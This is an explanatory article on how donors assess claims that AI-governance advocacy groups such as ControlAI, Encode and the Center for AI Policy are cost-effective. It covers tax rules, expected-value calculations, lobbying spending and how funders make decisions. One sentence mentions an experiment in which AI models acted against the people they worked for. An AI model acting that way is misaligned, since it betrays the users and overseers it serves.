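# Funding small AI-governance advocacy groups: how donors judge claims of cost-effectiveness

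## What these groups do and what a donor has to estimate

AI-governance advocacy groups are non-profit organisations that try to change what governments do about advanced artificial intelligence. They brief lawmakers, draft and promote bills, and organise the public to press their representatives. Their aims range from disclosure rules for AI companies to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across nearly all tasks. Many have fewer than twenty staff. They depend on donations from individuals and from institutional funders such as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose staff or appointed evaluators direct large sums.

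These groups argue to donors that even a slight improvement in a law's chances of passing could be worth many times what the campaign costs. A campaign might cost a million dollars, while the law it promotes would govern an entire industry for decades. Donors disagree about whether a given gift improves a law's chances at all, and about how to tell.

Five groups give an idea of the range:

- ControlAI seeks a global prohibition on superintelligence, mainly by meeting legislators one at a time in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) puts its staff at fewer than 15.
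- PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause work on the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, and relies on protests, volunteers and visits to lawmakers. It spent $249,000 in 2024, according to the tax-return figures on Lucido Data.
- Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 while in high school, backs state laws that make AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. Encode lists ten staff.
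- The Secure AI Project lobbies state legislatures for similar laws, often alongside Encode. It does not publish its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which a former congressman and a technology entrepreneur founded in late 2023, lobbies Congress on a broad range of AI issues. It had eight employees in 2024 and spent $2.59 million, according to the tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes such filings.

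Groups with similar demands can expect to do good in quite different ways. PauseAI US expects most of its effect to come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians treat as respectable, so that more moderate safety measures become possible even if no treaty follows. Its donors are therefore relying largely on laws that other people will write. ControlAI holds that only a ban averts the danger and declines to support policies that do not address that danger, such as moratoriums on data centres, so its donors are relying on the ban.

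### What the law lets each kind of group do

In the US, a group's legal form determines how much it may lobby and whether donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. The two common forms are named after subsections of the tax code. Gifts to a 501(c)(3), the ordinary charity, are deductible, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and no election campaigning. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation, may lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. It may also campaign, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code* (2024) explains. According to Telios Law's *Speak Up*, the reasoning is that a deductible gift includes money the government would otherwise have collected in tax, and charities should not spend that money on politics.

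For a donor who deducts at a 32% tax rate, a $100 gift to a 501(c)(3) costs $68. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible, so the group would have to achieve about 47% more with each dollar to be equally cost-effective for that donor.

By default, the limit on lobbying by a 501(c)(3) is vague. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers money, staff time and volunteer time when judging whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of what the group does. A group that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption. Most charities can instead choose a numerical test, described in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* and a guide from Political Law Briefing (2026). The yearly lobbying allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything beyond, up to a ceiling of $1 million, which a charity reaches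 when it spends $17 million a year. At most a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which in tax law means urging the public to press legislators about particular legislation. A charity that overspends on lobbying pays a 25% tax on the excess.

These limits matter for groups of this size. A charity with the same 2024 spending as PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3), could spend up to about $50,000 on lobbying, including up to about $12,000 on grassroots lobbying. A charity with ARI's 2024 budget could have spent roughly $280,000 on lobbying, but ARI, a 501(c)(4), paid $467,500 to outside lobbying firms alone. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode gave $10,000 to a Utah legislator's campaign account in January 2026. A 501(c)(3) may not make campaign contributions.

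Some organisations pair the two forms. ARI has a sister organisation for policy research. HIC (2026), a volunteer-organising group that seeks an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI, runs its training and public education through a 501(c)(3) and its work with election candidates through a 501(c)(4). In the UK, charitable status depends more on purpose than on spending. A charity may campaign in support of its charitable purposes, but a body that exists to change the law cannot be a charity. ControlAI's *About Us* page lists its UK entity as a private company limited by guarantee.

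### From money to reduced risk

A donation can make people safer only through several steps. It pays for staff, who produce outputs, which are things the group itself does or collects, such as meetings and signatures. Outputs may lead to outcomes, which are changes in what other people do, such as votes and laws. An outcome may or may not reduce the risk that worried the donor.

Tax returns document the early part of this chain fairly well. ARI spent about $1.35 million of its $2.59 million in 2024 on pay and benefits, according to the return on Siviq, and most of the rest on outside lobbyists, consultants and lawyers. Outputs are also easy to find, because the groups advertise them. Miotti counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026. PauseAI US counts 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) counts 125 signatories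 to ControlAI's statement on AI risk, which about three full-time advisers gathered in the UK over sixteen months. It judges that more money for this work is likely to be "among the most cost-effective interventions". The signatures are on record, but judging cost-effectiveness also requires estimating what they will lead to and how much safer that will make anyone.

Finally, a donor has to estimate how much a law lowers risk. Encode lists among its wins California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI companies to be open about their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers. But Revanur acknowledged to Qureshi (2026) that many of the companies were already submitting safety plans voluntarily. She said "the real win" was that the state government has built the capacity to regulate AI and could use it quickly if Washington does nothing. If she is right, a donor should mainly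 value that capacity, whose benefit depends on the federal government staying idle and California stepping in.

ControlAI's chain of steps is even longer. As Miotti describes it, briefings build awareness, awareness produces a coalition of countries, and the coalition passes national bans, then negotiates and enforces an international one. The group estimates in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that this budget would give it a "concrete chance" of success. An enforced international ban depends on every earlier step working, though partial success might still have some value.

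### The basic calculation

Most estimates of this kind, however elaborate, come down to one expression:

> value per dollar = (change in the probability of the policy × value of the policy) ÷ cost

This is a simple expected-value calculation, in which the donor multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products.

In an invented example, a bill has a 20% chance of passing without a campaign, and a campaign costing $1 million raises that to 22%. If the bill passes, the law will do $10 billion worth of good (any unit would work, including lives saved). The campaign adds 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million, of expected value, which is $200 for each dollar spent.

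Leverage is the claimed ratio between the value of a policy change and the money spent to obtain it. Here it is $10 billion to $1 million, or 10,000 to one. This ratio leaves out the change in probability, which would make it fifty times smaller. When a group quotes a very large ratio, the first thing to check is whether it already includes that change.

The estimate depends on the two-point change, which nobody can observe because the bill either passes or fails. If the campaign raised the chance of passing by only 0.2 points, each dollar bought $20 worth of good, but the visible result would be the same. Even if the bill passes, the chance that the campaign made the difference is only 2 in 22, or about 9%, assuming the campaign could help the bill but never hurt it. For a bill that went from 90% to 92%, the figure is about 2%. A group that backs bills already likely to pass can therefore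 build up an impressive list of laws while changing very little.

A donor also has to estimate what would have happened without the campaign, which evaluators call the counterfactual. The calculation above assumed that if the bill failed, no such law would ever pass. Suppose instead that the legislature would have passed the same law a year later. The campaign still adds the same chance of success, but success brings the law only one year sooner. If the $10 billion of benefit is spread evenly over twenty years, a year is worth $500 million, and the value per dollar drops from $200 to $10.

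| If the bill fails this year | Value of winning now | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| No such law ever passes | $10 billion | $200 |
| The same law passes a year later; benefits spread evenly over 20 years | $500 million | $10 |
| 60% chance it passes a year later, 40% chance it never does; benefits spread evenly | $4.3 billion | $86 |
| The same law passes a year later, but half of all the benefit falls in that first year | $5 billion | $100 |

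The third row is probably closest to what a donor faces, and nearly all of its value comes from the 40% chance of "never". The last row shows why people who expect dangerous AI soon care so much about delay. If the coming year is the critical one, a law that arrives a year late loses much of its value.

California provides a real example of delay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. In hindsight, a donor whose money got SB 1047 signed would have gained a stronger law one year earlier, which is much less than the difference between a law and no law. But Revanur argues in her interview with Qureshi that SB 1047's failure helped make SB 53 possible. If she is right, money spent on SB 1047 did some good, even though the basic formula gives a failed bill no value.

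A donor also has to estimate what would have happened without their own gift. If another donor would have covered the same budget, the gift changed how that other donor spent their money and may not have affected the bill.

All the figures so far are averages over the whole $1 million, but a donor needs to know the marginal impact, the difference that the next dollar makes. Say the first $500,000 of the invented campaign paid for an experienced lobbyist and raised the odds by 1.6 points, while the second $500,000 paid for advertisements and added 0.4. The average is still $200 per dollar, but the second half yields only $80 per dollar. Marginal impact can also be higher than the average, as when a group is just short of what it needs to make its first important hire.

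A group's record shows what it did with past donations, but new donations often fund different work. ARI built its record in Congress. In September 2026 it announced a programme to work on legislation across all 50 states, with new staff, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). Its record in Congress is only indirect evidence of what a gift to the state programme would achieve. Small, specific requests are easier to assess. PauseAI US, for example, has asked for $10,000 for two years of software that guides supporters through calls to their representatives and logs the calls. A donor knows what that money would buy but still has to guess what an additional phone call is worth.

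### Why a donor cannot simply count the results

Donors who like calculations of this kind often learned them from global health, where insecticide-treated nets against malaria are the standard example. Researchers have run trials in which some villages received nets and others did not, and counted the children who died in each. With the effect established, a charity can count the nets it hands out and check whether families sleep under them. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that foundations and government agencies in health and development increasingly ask for randomised trials or similar evidence. They describe an unusual difficulty in the AI field, where people get little feedback about which strategies succeed because some of the harms they hope to prevent may appear only in the future.

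There are too few AI laws to estimate statistically how much a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing. To distinguish a 22% pass rate from a 20% one, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a researcher would need about 6,500 bills with a campaign behind them and another 6,500 without. By Encode's count, the US has three landmark state laws on frontier AI. The groups themselves can't easily predict which efforts will succeed either. Revanur admitted to Qureshi that Encode often puts resources into efforts it recognizes as failures only "after the fact".

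Laws also take time to have effects. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which requires independent audits of large AI developers, on July 6, 2026, but most of its provisions do not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Any catastrophe the audits might prevent could be years off, and if none happens, there will be no record of whether the audits prevented one. Donors will have to make many more decisions before evidence arrives.

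Several groups usually work on the same bill. The Washington Examiner found in public records that Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same Nebraska lobbying firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 there between January and mid-March 2026. Both supported a transparency bill that a Republican legislator had introduced that January. A donor to either group could truthfully claim to have helped fund the campaign for the bill, but couldn't work out their share of the credit from the spending records.

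Some of the most relevant evidence is private. In a funding request on the donation platform Manifund, PauseAI US listed among its expected work "lots of behind the scenes things I unfortunately can't discuss". There can be good reasons for this discretion, since a legislator who changes her mind after a meeting may not want to credit the lobbyist. The donor then has to rely on the group's own account or the opinion of someone who knows the people involved.

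## The case that advocacy is the best use of an extra dollar

In April 2026, Andrea Miotti, Alex Amadori and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI published an estimate of what donors could achieve by funding the group's campaign. They put the chance of an international ban on superintelligence at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with a budget of around $500 million. They call the smaller budget a long shot and say the probabilities are mostly gut feeling. The $50 million figure could be anything from $30 million to $80 million.

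A 10% chance of a ban at this price looks like an extraordinary bargain to anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. Suppose the campaign costs $150 million over three years, and a ban would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which is less than many of its supporters would say. About eight billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of a ban would save 80 million lives on average, at less than $2 each. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, each life would still cost less than $2,000, and these figures leave out everyone not yet born. A donor who thinks the 10% is wishful can therefore still find the case persuasive, as long as money raises the probability a little.

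By ControlAI's estimates, the first $50 million buys ten percentage points, or one point for every $5 million. The next $450 million buys twenty points, at $22.5 million each, so each early dollar does more than four times as much as a later one. But the 10% is the total chance of a ban, so a donor should subtract whatever chance it already has. ControlAI also describes $50 million as roughly what it needs for a real chance of success. If much smaller budgets achieve little, the value of a $100,000 gift depends on whether other donors supply the rest.

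### What $50 million a year would buy

ControlAI would spend much of the money on staff. It would hire about 18 full-time advocates to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months, though it isn't sure how often they would get past the staff to the members themselves. About six more would focus on legislators in a few high-priority states. ControlAI would also more than triple its work in the UK and match its current effort there in every other G7 country and at the EU's institutions. A further $5 million a year would pay for at least one advocate in each of many other countries, including almost all of the G20.

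Another $16 million would go on advertising space. ControlAI expects this to buy around two billion views in the US, ten times what it gets now, but online advertising prices vary so much that the total could be as low as 700 million or as high as 5.3 billion. Near the low end, each American adult would see an advertisement about three times. ControlAI thinks people need to see each key message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so it might instead show its advertisements about 30 times each to a tenth of adults. Reaching so few people would fall well short of the "pervasive" awareness it says a ban requires. With $500 million, it expects to reach every US citizen at least a dozen times.

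ControlAI also hopes to expand its mailing list from 180,000 people to two million within a year. About 2% of subscribers currently contact their lawmakers when asked. At that rate, each request to the larger list would produce about 40,000 responses, or about 90 per congressional district if subscribers were spread evenly across the country. ControlAI would instead concentrate on selected states, possibly swing states, so that lawmakers there notice.

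### Why a small budget might be enough

ControlAI believes that ignorance is the main obstacle to a ban. Most of the lawmakers it meets have never had anyone explain extinction risk to them, and haven't heard of the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads called reducing that risk a global priority. ControlAI blames this ignorance on experts who worry about extinction in private but soften their language in public. In its experience, one honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker's support. If it is right, a campaign can make quick progress just by telling people about the risk.

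Jason Green-Lowe found similar gaps while running the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later the director of a lawmaker's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

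More money helps only if ControlAI can repeat its early results, and it thinks it can. It organises its work like a sales operation, counting each step and keeping the steps simple enough for a recent graduate to learn. A group that relied on a few brilliant people could not do ten times as much with ten times the money. ControlAI's best example is Canada, where one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings on AI risk. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one country and one employee, who may be unusually good at the job. ControlAI also says the competition for lawmakers' attention is fiercest in the US.

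The other half of ControlAI's argument is that almost nobody wants humanity to die out. Ordinary political campaigns are expensive because each side spends money to cancel out the other's. ControlAI's examples include roughly $400 million spent on abortion campaigns in the US in 2024 and $220 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure. It expects far less resistance to preventing extinction, because extinction would harm rich and poor, left and right, and every country. It also thinks opponents would find it harder to confuse the public about such a stark danger. If the campaign is nearly uncontested, $50 million might achieve things that hundreds of millions can't in a contested one.

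People who oppose extinction can still disagree about a ban. Some think superintelligence is far off, or that companies will learn to control it. Others fear that a rival country would build it anyway. ControlAI accepts that a ban would slow general-purpose AI and mean giving up economic and military advantages, and that its supporters might have to reward or pressure reluctant countries. The companies and governments with the most to lose would have good reason to resist, and could do so by disputing the size of the risk. So the argument is most convincing for asking lawmakers to express concern, which is mainly what ControlAI has done so far. It gets weaker as lawmakers move towards a bill that would impose costs on particular companies.

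### How neglected advocacy is

Other advocates emphasise how few people do this work and how little money it gets. The first people to work on a problem can usually take the easiest opportunities, so an extra dollar tends to do more where few others have spent anything.

In his 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that the US has about three AI-governance researchers for every advocate and should have more advocates than researchers. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He left out the ten people at his own centre, which was running out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio from 3.6 to 3.1. He did not publish the list, so most readers can't check how he classified people who do both kinds of work.

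Green-Lowe reasons that research changes policy only by making advocates more effective, so it does little good when there are few advocates to use it. In the simplest mathematical model of this argument, the effect on policy is proportional to the number of researchers times the number of advocates. One more advocate then adds 3.6 times as much as one more researcher, and the ideal split is half and half. But those results depend on the two kinds of work mattering equally. It can take several people to prepare a case that one lawyer argues in court. If AI policy is like that, three researchers per advocate could be about right.

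Funding also looks lopsided. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's estimated in 2025 that direct advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year out of perhaps $800 million. The estimate was loose, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%, because many grants are private. It is also already dated. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), that group, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards, had raised four times that yearly sum by June 2026. Public First Action has ties to three political action committees, which spend money on elections, so its success doesn't mean that groups briefing lawmakers are well funded. But donors can no longer assume that the whole field is short of money.

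Advocates urging donors to support 501(c)(4)s in 2026 said that AI companies spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. Lobbying disclosures support the claim of a large gap, but both numbers are misleading.

The $100 million is roughly what eleven large technology companies spent on all federal lobbying. The biggest of them also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Counting by subject is also difficult. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025, and the big technology companies spent millions more on in-house lobbyists. But the firms' clients come from many industries and include ARI, which belongs on the other side of the comparison. Public Citizen's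 *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, but many of them also lobbied on other subjects.

The $310,000 is what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spends considerably more. It reported $230,000 of lobbying in a single quarter in a Senate filing (ARI, 2024). Legis1, a political news and data service, puts ARI's total at $2.81 million since April 2024, but that may count some payments twice, because a group's own reports normally include what it pays outside firms. Even so, ARI has probably spent $1 million to $1.5 million a year. A defender of the original comparison could reply that ARI works on many AI issues besides catastrophic risk.

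A narrower comparison would include only companies whose main business is building frontier AI. OpenAI spent $2.99 million on lobbying in 2025, and Anthropic spent less than $3.6 million. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent nearly $2 million in the second, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the two quarters together exceeded its 2025 total.

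| Industry lobbying in 2025 | Advocacy lobbying per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven technology companies, all issues: about $105 million | Center for AI Safety Action Fund: $310,000 | About 340 to 1 |
| Eleven technology companies, all issues: about $105 million | ARI: roughly $1 million to $1.5 million | 70 to 1 up to 105 to 1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: under $6.6 million | ARI: roughly $1 million to $1.5 million | At most about 7 to 1 |

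Anthropic is counted entirely on the industry's side even in the last row, although the company gave Public First Action $20 million. The larger companies do have far more people in Washington. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress.

Being heavily outspent doesn't make a donor's dollar more powerful. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, a simplification economists often use. Against $100 million, raising an advocacy campaign's budget from $1 million to $2 million increases its chance from about 1% to 2%. Against $10 million, the same extra million increases it from 9% to 17%. An advocate should therefore prefer issues on which opponents spend little, and ControlAI believes it has found one. But the claim that industry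 money is blocking safety laws is hard to reconcile with the claim that the contest over superintelligence is unlike ordinary politics. Both could be true if industry lobbyists work mostly on other issues, but then their $100 million shouldn't be compared with the budget of a campaign against extinction.

### Acting now or doing more research

Lawmakers who have never had a briefing and proposals that nobody has taken up are better evidence of neglect than spending ratios. Green-Lowe calls these proposals "orphaned" policies, meaning that researchers have suggested them but nobody has worked them out in detail or championed them in politics. If he is right, another good idea will probably go unused too, while another advocate could present an existing idea to a legislator.

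Advocacy has a further advantage for people who expect dangerous AI soon, because research affects the world only after someone turns it into policy. In a hypothetical example, funding advocacy produces a law in two years, while funding research produces an equally good law in five. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% in each year without a law, the chance of getting the law in time is 64% with advocacy and 33% with research, so advocacy is worth about twice as much. If the yearly chance is 5%, the figures are 90% and 77%, and research could make up the difference by producing a somewhat better law.

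Advocates argue that legislators can act quickly after a crisis only if someone has a draft ready and has already earned their trust, which can take years. They therefore disagree with donors who would rather wait for an alarming accident to change politicians' minds. Some also expect AI to do more and more of the research, while legislators will still need other people to persuade them. Funding human advocates would then become more valuable over time, and funding human researchers less valuable.

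Short timelines are a problem for slow campaigns too. If only three years remain, ControlAI may not complete its long chain of steps in time, and a donor might do better to support a modest law that could pass this year, or technical work that companies could use immediately. Urgency is a reason to fund whatever can take effect soonest, which will sometimes be advocacy.

Researchers reply that advocates need detailed proposals to promote. A lawmaker who likes the idea of banning superintelligence will want to know how the law would define it, how inspectors would catch a violation, and what would happen if China refused to join. ControlAI evidently agrees, since its $50 million plan includes policy researchers and parliamentary lawyers to write definitions, national bills and outlines of an international agreement. Each additional country adds work because legal systems differ.

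The Center for AI Policy faced this problem with its model bill, which identified the most advanced systems partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Critics complained that such thresholds would soon be out of date. Green-Lowe replied that the bill would create an office to revise them, and that an imperfect law would still protect people in the meantime. Research can also help advocates persuade policymakers. The head of one French think tank wants many more people to move from research into advocacy, but when presenting to policymakers, relies on an experiment in which AI models acted against the people they worked for.

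Green-Lowe would keep perhaps 10% or 20% of the field on drafting, polling and similar work that advocates can use directly. He objects mainly to papers with no recommendation for anyone in particular to act on. The two sides disagree more about how much usable research already exists than about whether research is useful, and how much exists depends on the policy. A group promoting transparency rules can copy laws that California and other states have already passed, so an extra dollar for advocates probably does more there than an extra dollar for researchers. No country has enacted a ban on superintelligence that others could copy, so ControlAI's donors are relying much more on research that someone still has to do.

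## How large funders decide, and the dispute over the Center for AI Policy

A few dozen people direct most of the money for AI safety. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026, or roughly $17 million to $33 million per full-time position. Hazell spent only 20 minutes on the estimate, but he knows the field well. He had just finished two and a half years on the AI governance team at Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

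### Judging people, plans and gaps

Much of a grantmaker's work begins with an application. The grantmaker reads it, investigates, and writes a recommendation that senior colleagues can accept or reject. Hazell calls this passive grantmaking, though the grantmaker may change the plan considerably, for instance by suggesting an extra hire or making half the money conditional on milestones. In active grantmaking, staff look for important work that nobody is doing and persuade someone to do it. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other things, such as advising grantees and introducing people to each other.

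A formula helps little with most of this. Before an application exists, someone has to decide which gaps matter and who could fill them. Even when a plan is good, the grantmaker has to judge whether the team will carry it out. Coefficient Giving's published criteria for AI governance proposals are a convincing account of how the work will help, a track record, good strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and a suitable scale. It weighs these "holistically" and doesn't assign points.

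Hazell's best public example of success is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what was then a student side project. The first full cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But advocacy groups have no measure of success as convenient as counting graduates a few years later. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and suggests that prospective grantmakers ask for more evidence in private. Donors without the contacts to do so can't compare those successes with the failures that also go undisclosed.

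The case for working this way goes back to *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few will succeed greatly, much as venture capitalists do. One of Karnofsky's examples is Katharine McCormick, an heiress who funded much of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. A funder who insists on strong evidence or expert agreement beforehand will miss many such projects. Karnofsky accepted that Open Philanthropy would therefore make grants it could not fully justify in writing.

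A hits-based funder's judgement is hard to assess from its results. Suppose each of ten grants has a 10% chance of success, and a success is worth fifty times what the grant cost. Each grant is worth five times its cost on average, but the chance that all ten fail is 35%. For a worse funder, whose grants succeed half as often, that chance is 60%. Ten failures are therefore only weak evidence of bad judgement, and for advocacy it may take years to find out whether a grant failed.

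Karnofsky recognised that a small circle relying on its own judgement could become "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views", and that friendships between funders and grantees could make it hard to see a grant's merits clearly.

Refusals are hard to interpret too. Hazell regularly saw proposals wait too long or get rejected even though they looked good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Grantmakers also turn down work they like when the person whose money they are spending doesn't want to support it. Another donor who hears that Coefficient Giving refused a group would need to know which of these happened.

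### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also relies on individual judgement, but uses an algorithm to combine the judgements of several people. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. SFF recruits outside evaluators, called recommenders, for each round. In 2025, twelve recommenders recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

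The "S" stands for simulation. After reading and debating the applications, each recommender draws a curve for every group they might fund, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows. In an early version, recommenders chose the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent between those points. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much of his money each one allocates. The software then simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving $1,000 at a time to the group they think would use it best, given what everyone has already contributed. Tallinn can then adjust the result.

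In an invented example, Ann and Ben each direct $100,000. They are considering an advocacy group that could use up to $100,000 and a research group that could use up to $200,000. Ann rates the first dollar to the advocacy group at 10 and to the research group at 5. Ben, who doubts that lobbying works, rates them at 1 and 8. Both donors' ratings of each additional dollar fall in a straight line, reaching zero when the group has all the money it could use.

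Ann first funds advocacy, and Ben funds research. When each has given about $67,000, Ann's rating for another dollar of advocacy has dropped from 10 to 3.3, and Ben's gifts have lowered her rating for another dollar of research to 3.3 as well. She then splits her money between the two groups, while Ben continues to fund research. The advocacy group ends up with $80,000 and the research group with $120,000.

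| Who directs the money | Advocacy group | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben, $100,000 each | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Ann $50,000, Ben $150,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Ben alone, $200,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| One person with the average of their ratings, $200,000 | About $63,000 | About $137,000 |
| Ann and Ben, $100,000 each, if both believe the advocacy group could use $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

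One enthusiastic recommender helps the advocacy group more than lukewarm support from everyone would. Ann gets the same split she would have chosen if she had controlled the whole $200,000, because Ben pays for most of the research she wanted. Recommenders therefore have a reason to understate how much they like a group that others will fund anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as a recommender four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people could game the system in such ways but thinks the others would notice.

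Applicants have an incentive to ask for a lot. If the advocacy group convinces both recommenders that it could use $200,000, its grant rises by $20,000, although neither rates its first dollar any higher. That is the right result if the group has a real plan for the extra money. SFF also doesn't allow the curves to rise, so a recommender can't accurately show that a group is just short of what it needs for an important hire.

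SFF's 2025 grant recommendations show how much can depend on a few people. SFF divided its recommenders into a main panel of six and two panels of three, which it called the Freedom and Fairness tracks. Encode got $516,000, of which $504,000 came from the Freedom panel and only $12,000 from the main one. SFF also created a simulated recommender by averaging everyone's ratings, which allocated Encode nothing. The Freedom panel also accounted for $331,000 of the Secure AI Project's $383,000. Support for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was broader, with $445,000 from the main panel, $228,000 from the Freedom panel and $98,000 from the simulated recommender. A donor who treats an SFF grant as an endorsement should check how many panels supported it.

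Recommenders also have very little time. Mowshowitz says the 2026 round left them with more than 200 applications after an initial filter, and that SFF expects each recommender to spend about 30 hours. That allows at most nine minutes per application. He says he has sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt rushed. Another recommender from that round complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the process is slow and unpleasant for everyone, but guesses that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. These judgements come from experienced insiders but don't rest on a record of what past grants accomplished.

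### What the Center for AI Policy did

The Center for AI Policy asked both of these funders and several others for money before its funds ran out in 2025. In May of that year, Green-Lowe described its work in detail in an appeal for donations to keep it open.

The Center launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It hired its first professionals that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe had joined as legislative director and kept that job after he became executive director. He also wrote all the funding applications until October 2024. The Center reached its maximum of ten staff only in January 2025 and averaged about six.

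It mainly asked Congress to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small federal office would check the audits and could block a system's release. Green-Lowe didn't ask for a ban or a pause because he found that congressional staffers responded to such ideas with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. ControlAI reports a very different experience, though much of it comes from outside the US.

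In less than two years, the Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices and hosted 20 events. News outlets featured it 46 times. It published a complete model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to give private auditors a larger role, hoping to attract Republicans. In February 2025 it brought student teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI to congressional staff.

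The best evidence of influence is that offices accepted the Center's edits to draft legislation in three cases. Green-Lowe says such edits would, for example, strengthen a safety office, protect the financial independence of safety officials, or make sure that new powers go to an agency able to use them. None of the bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. He won't name the offices because that would break Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered or whether the offices would have made them anyway.

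Other signs of influence are public but weaker. Three congressional offices quoted the Center in press releases about bills it had endorsed. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Several offices also invited it to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, which Congress has to pass. It had submitted fifteen proposals by the time of the appeal.

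Green-Lowe estimates that the Center cost about $2 million in total. If the three edits were all it achieved, each cost more than $600,000. But he saw the meetings mainly as preparation for a crisis that might make Congress act. On that theory, two years without a law is roughly what one should expect whether the Center was doing well or badly. After it closed, a former research fellow there concluded that nobody really knows how much difference it made.

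The Center for AI Policy raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and recruiting an employee took Green-Lowe about 80 times as long as raising that person's salary. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and several smaller donors turned it down. By May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. In June it stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least $900,000 in total.

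### Why the funders said no

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation, in an email that Green-Lowe later published. It praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It said the Center's lobbying record was better than it had first thought, but still not strong enough. It also said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups, because political sensitivities and the lack of a tax deduction make their funding scarce. It added that several other organisations were now doing good advocacy and there weren't enough donors to fund them all.

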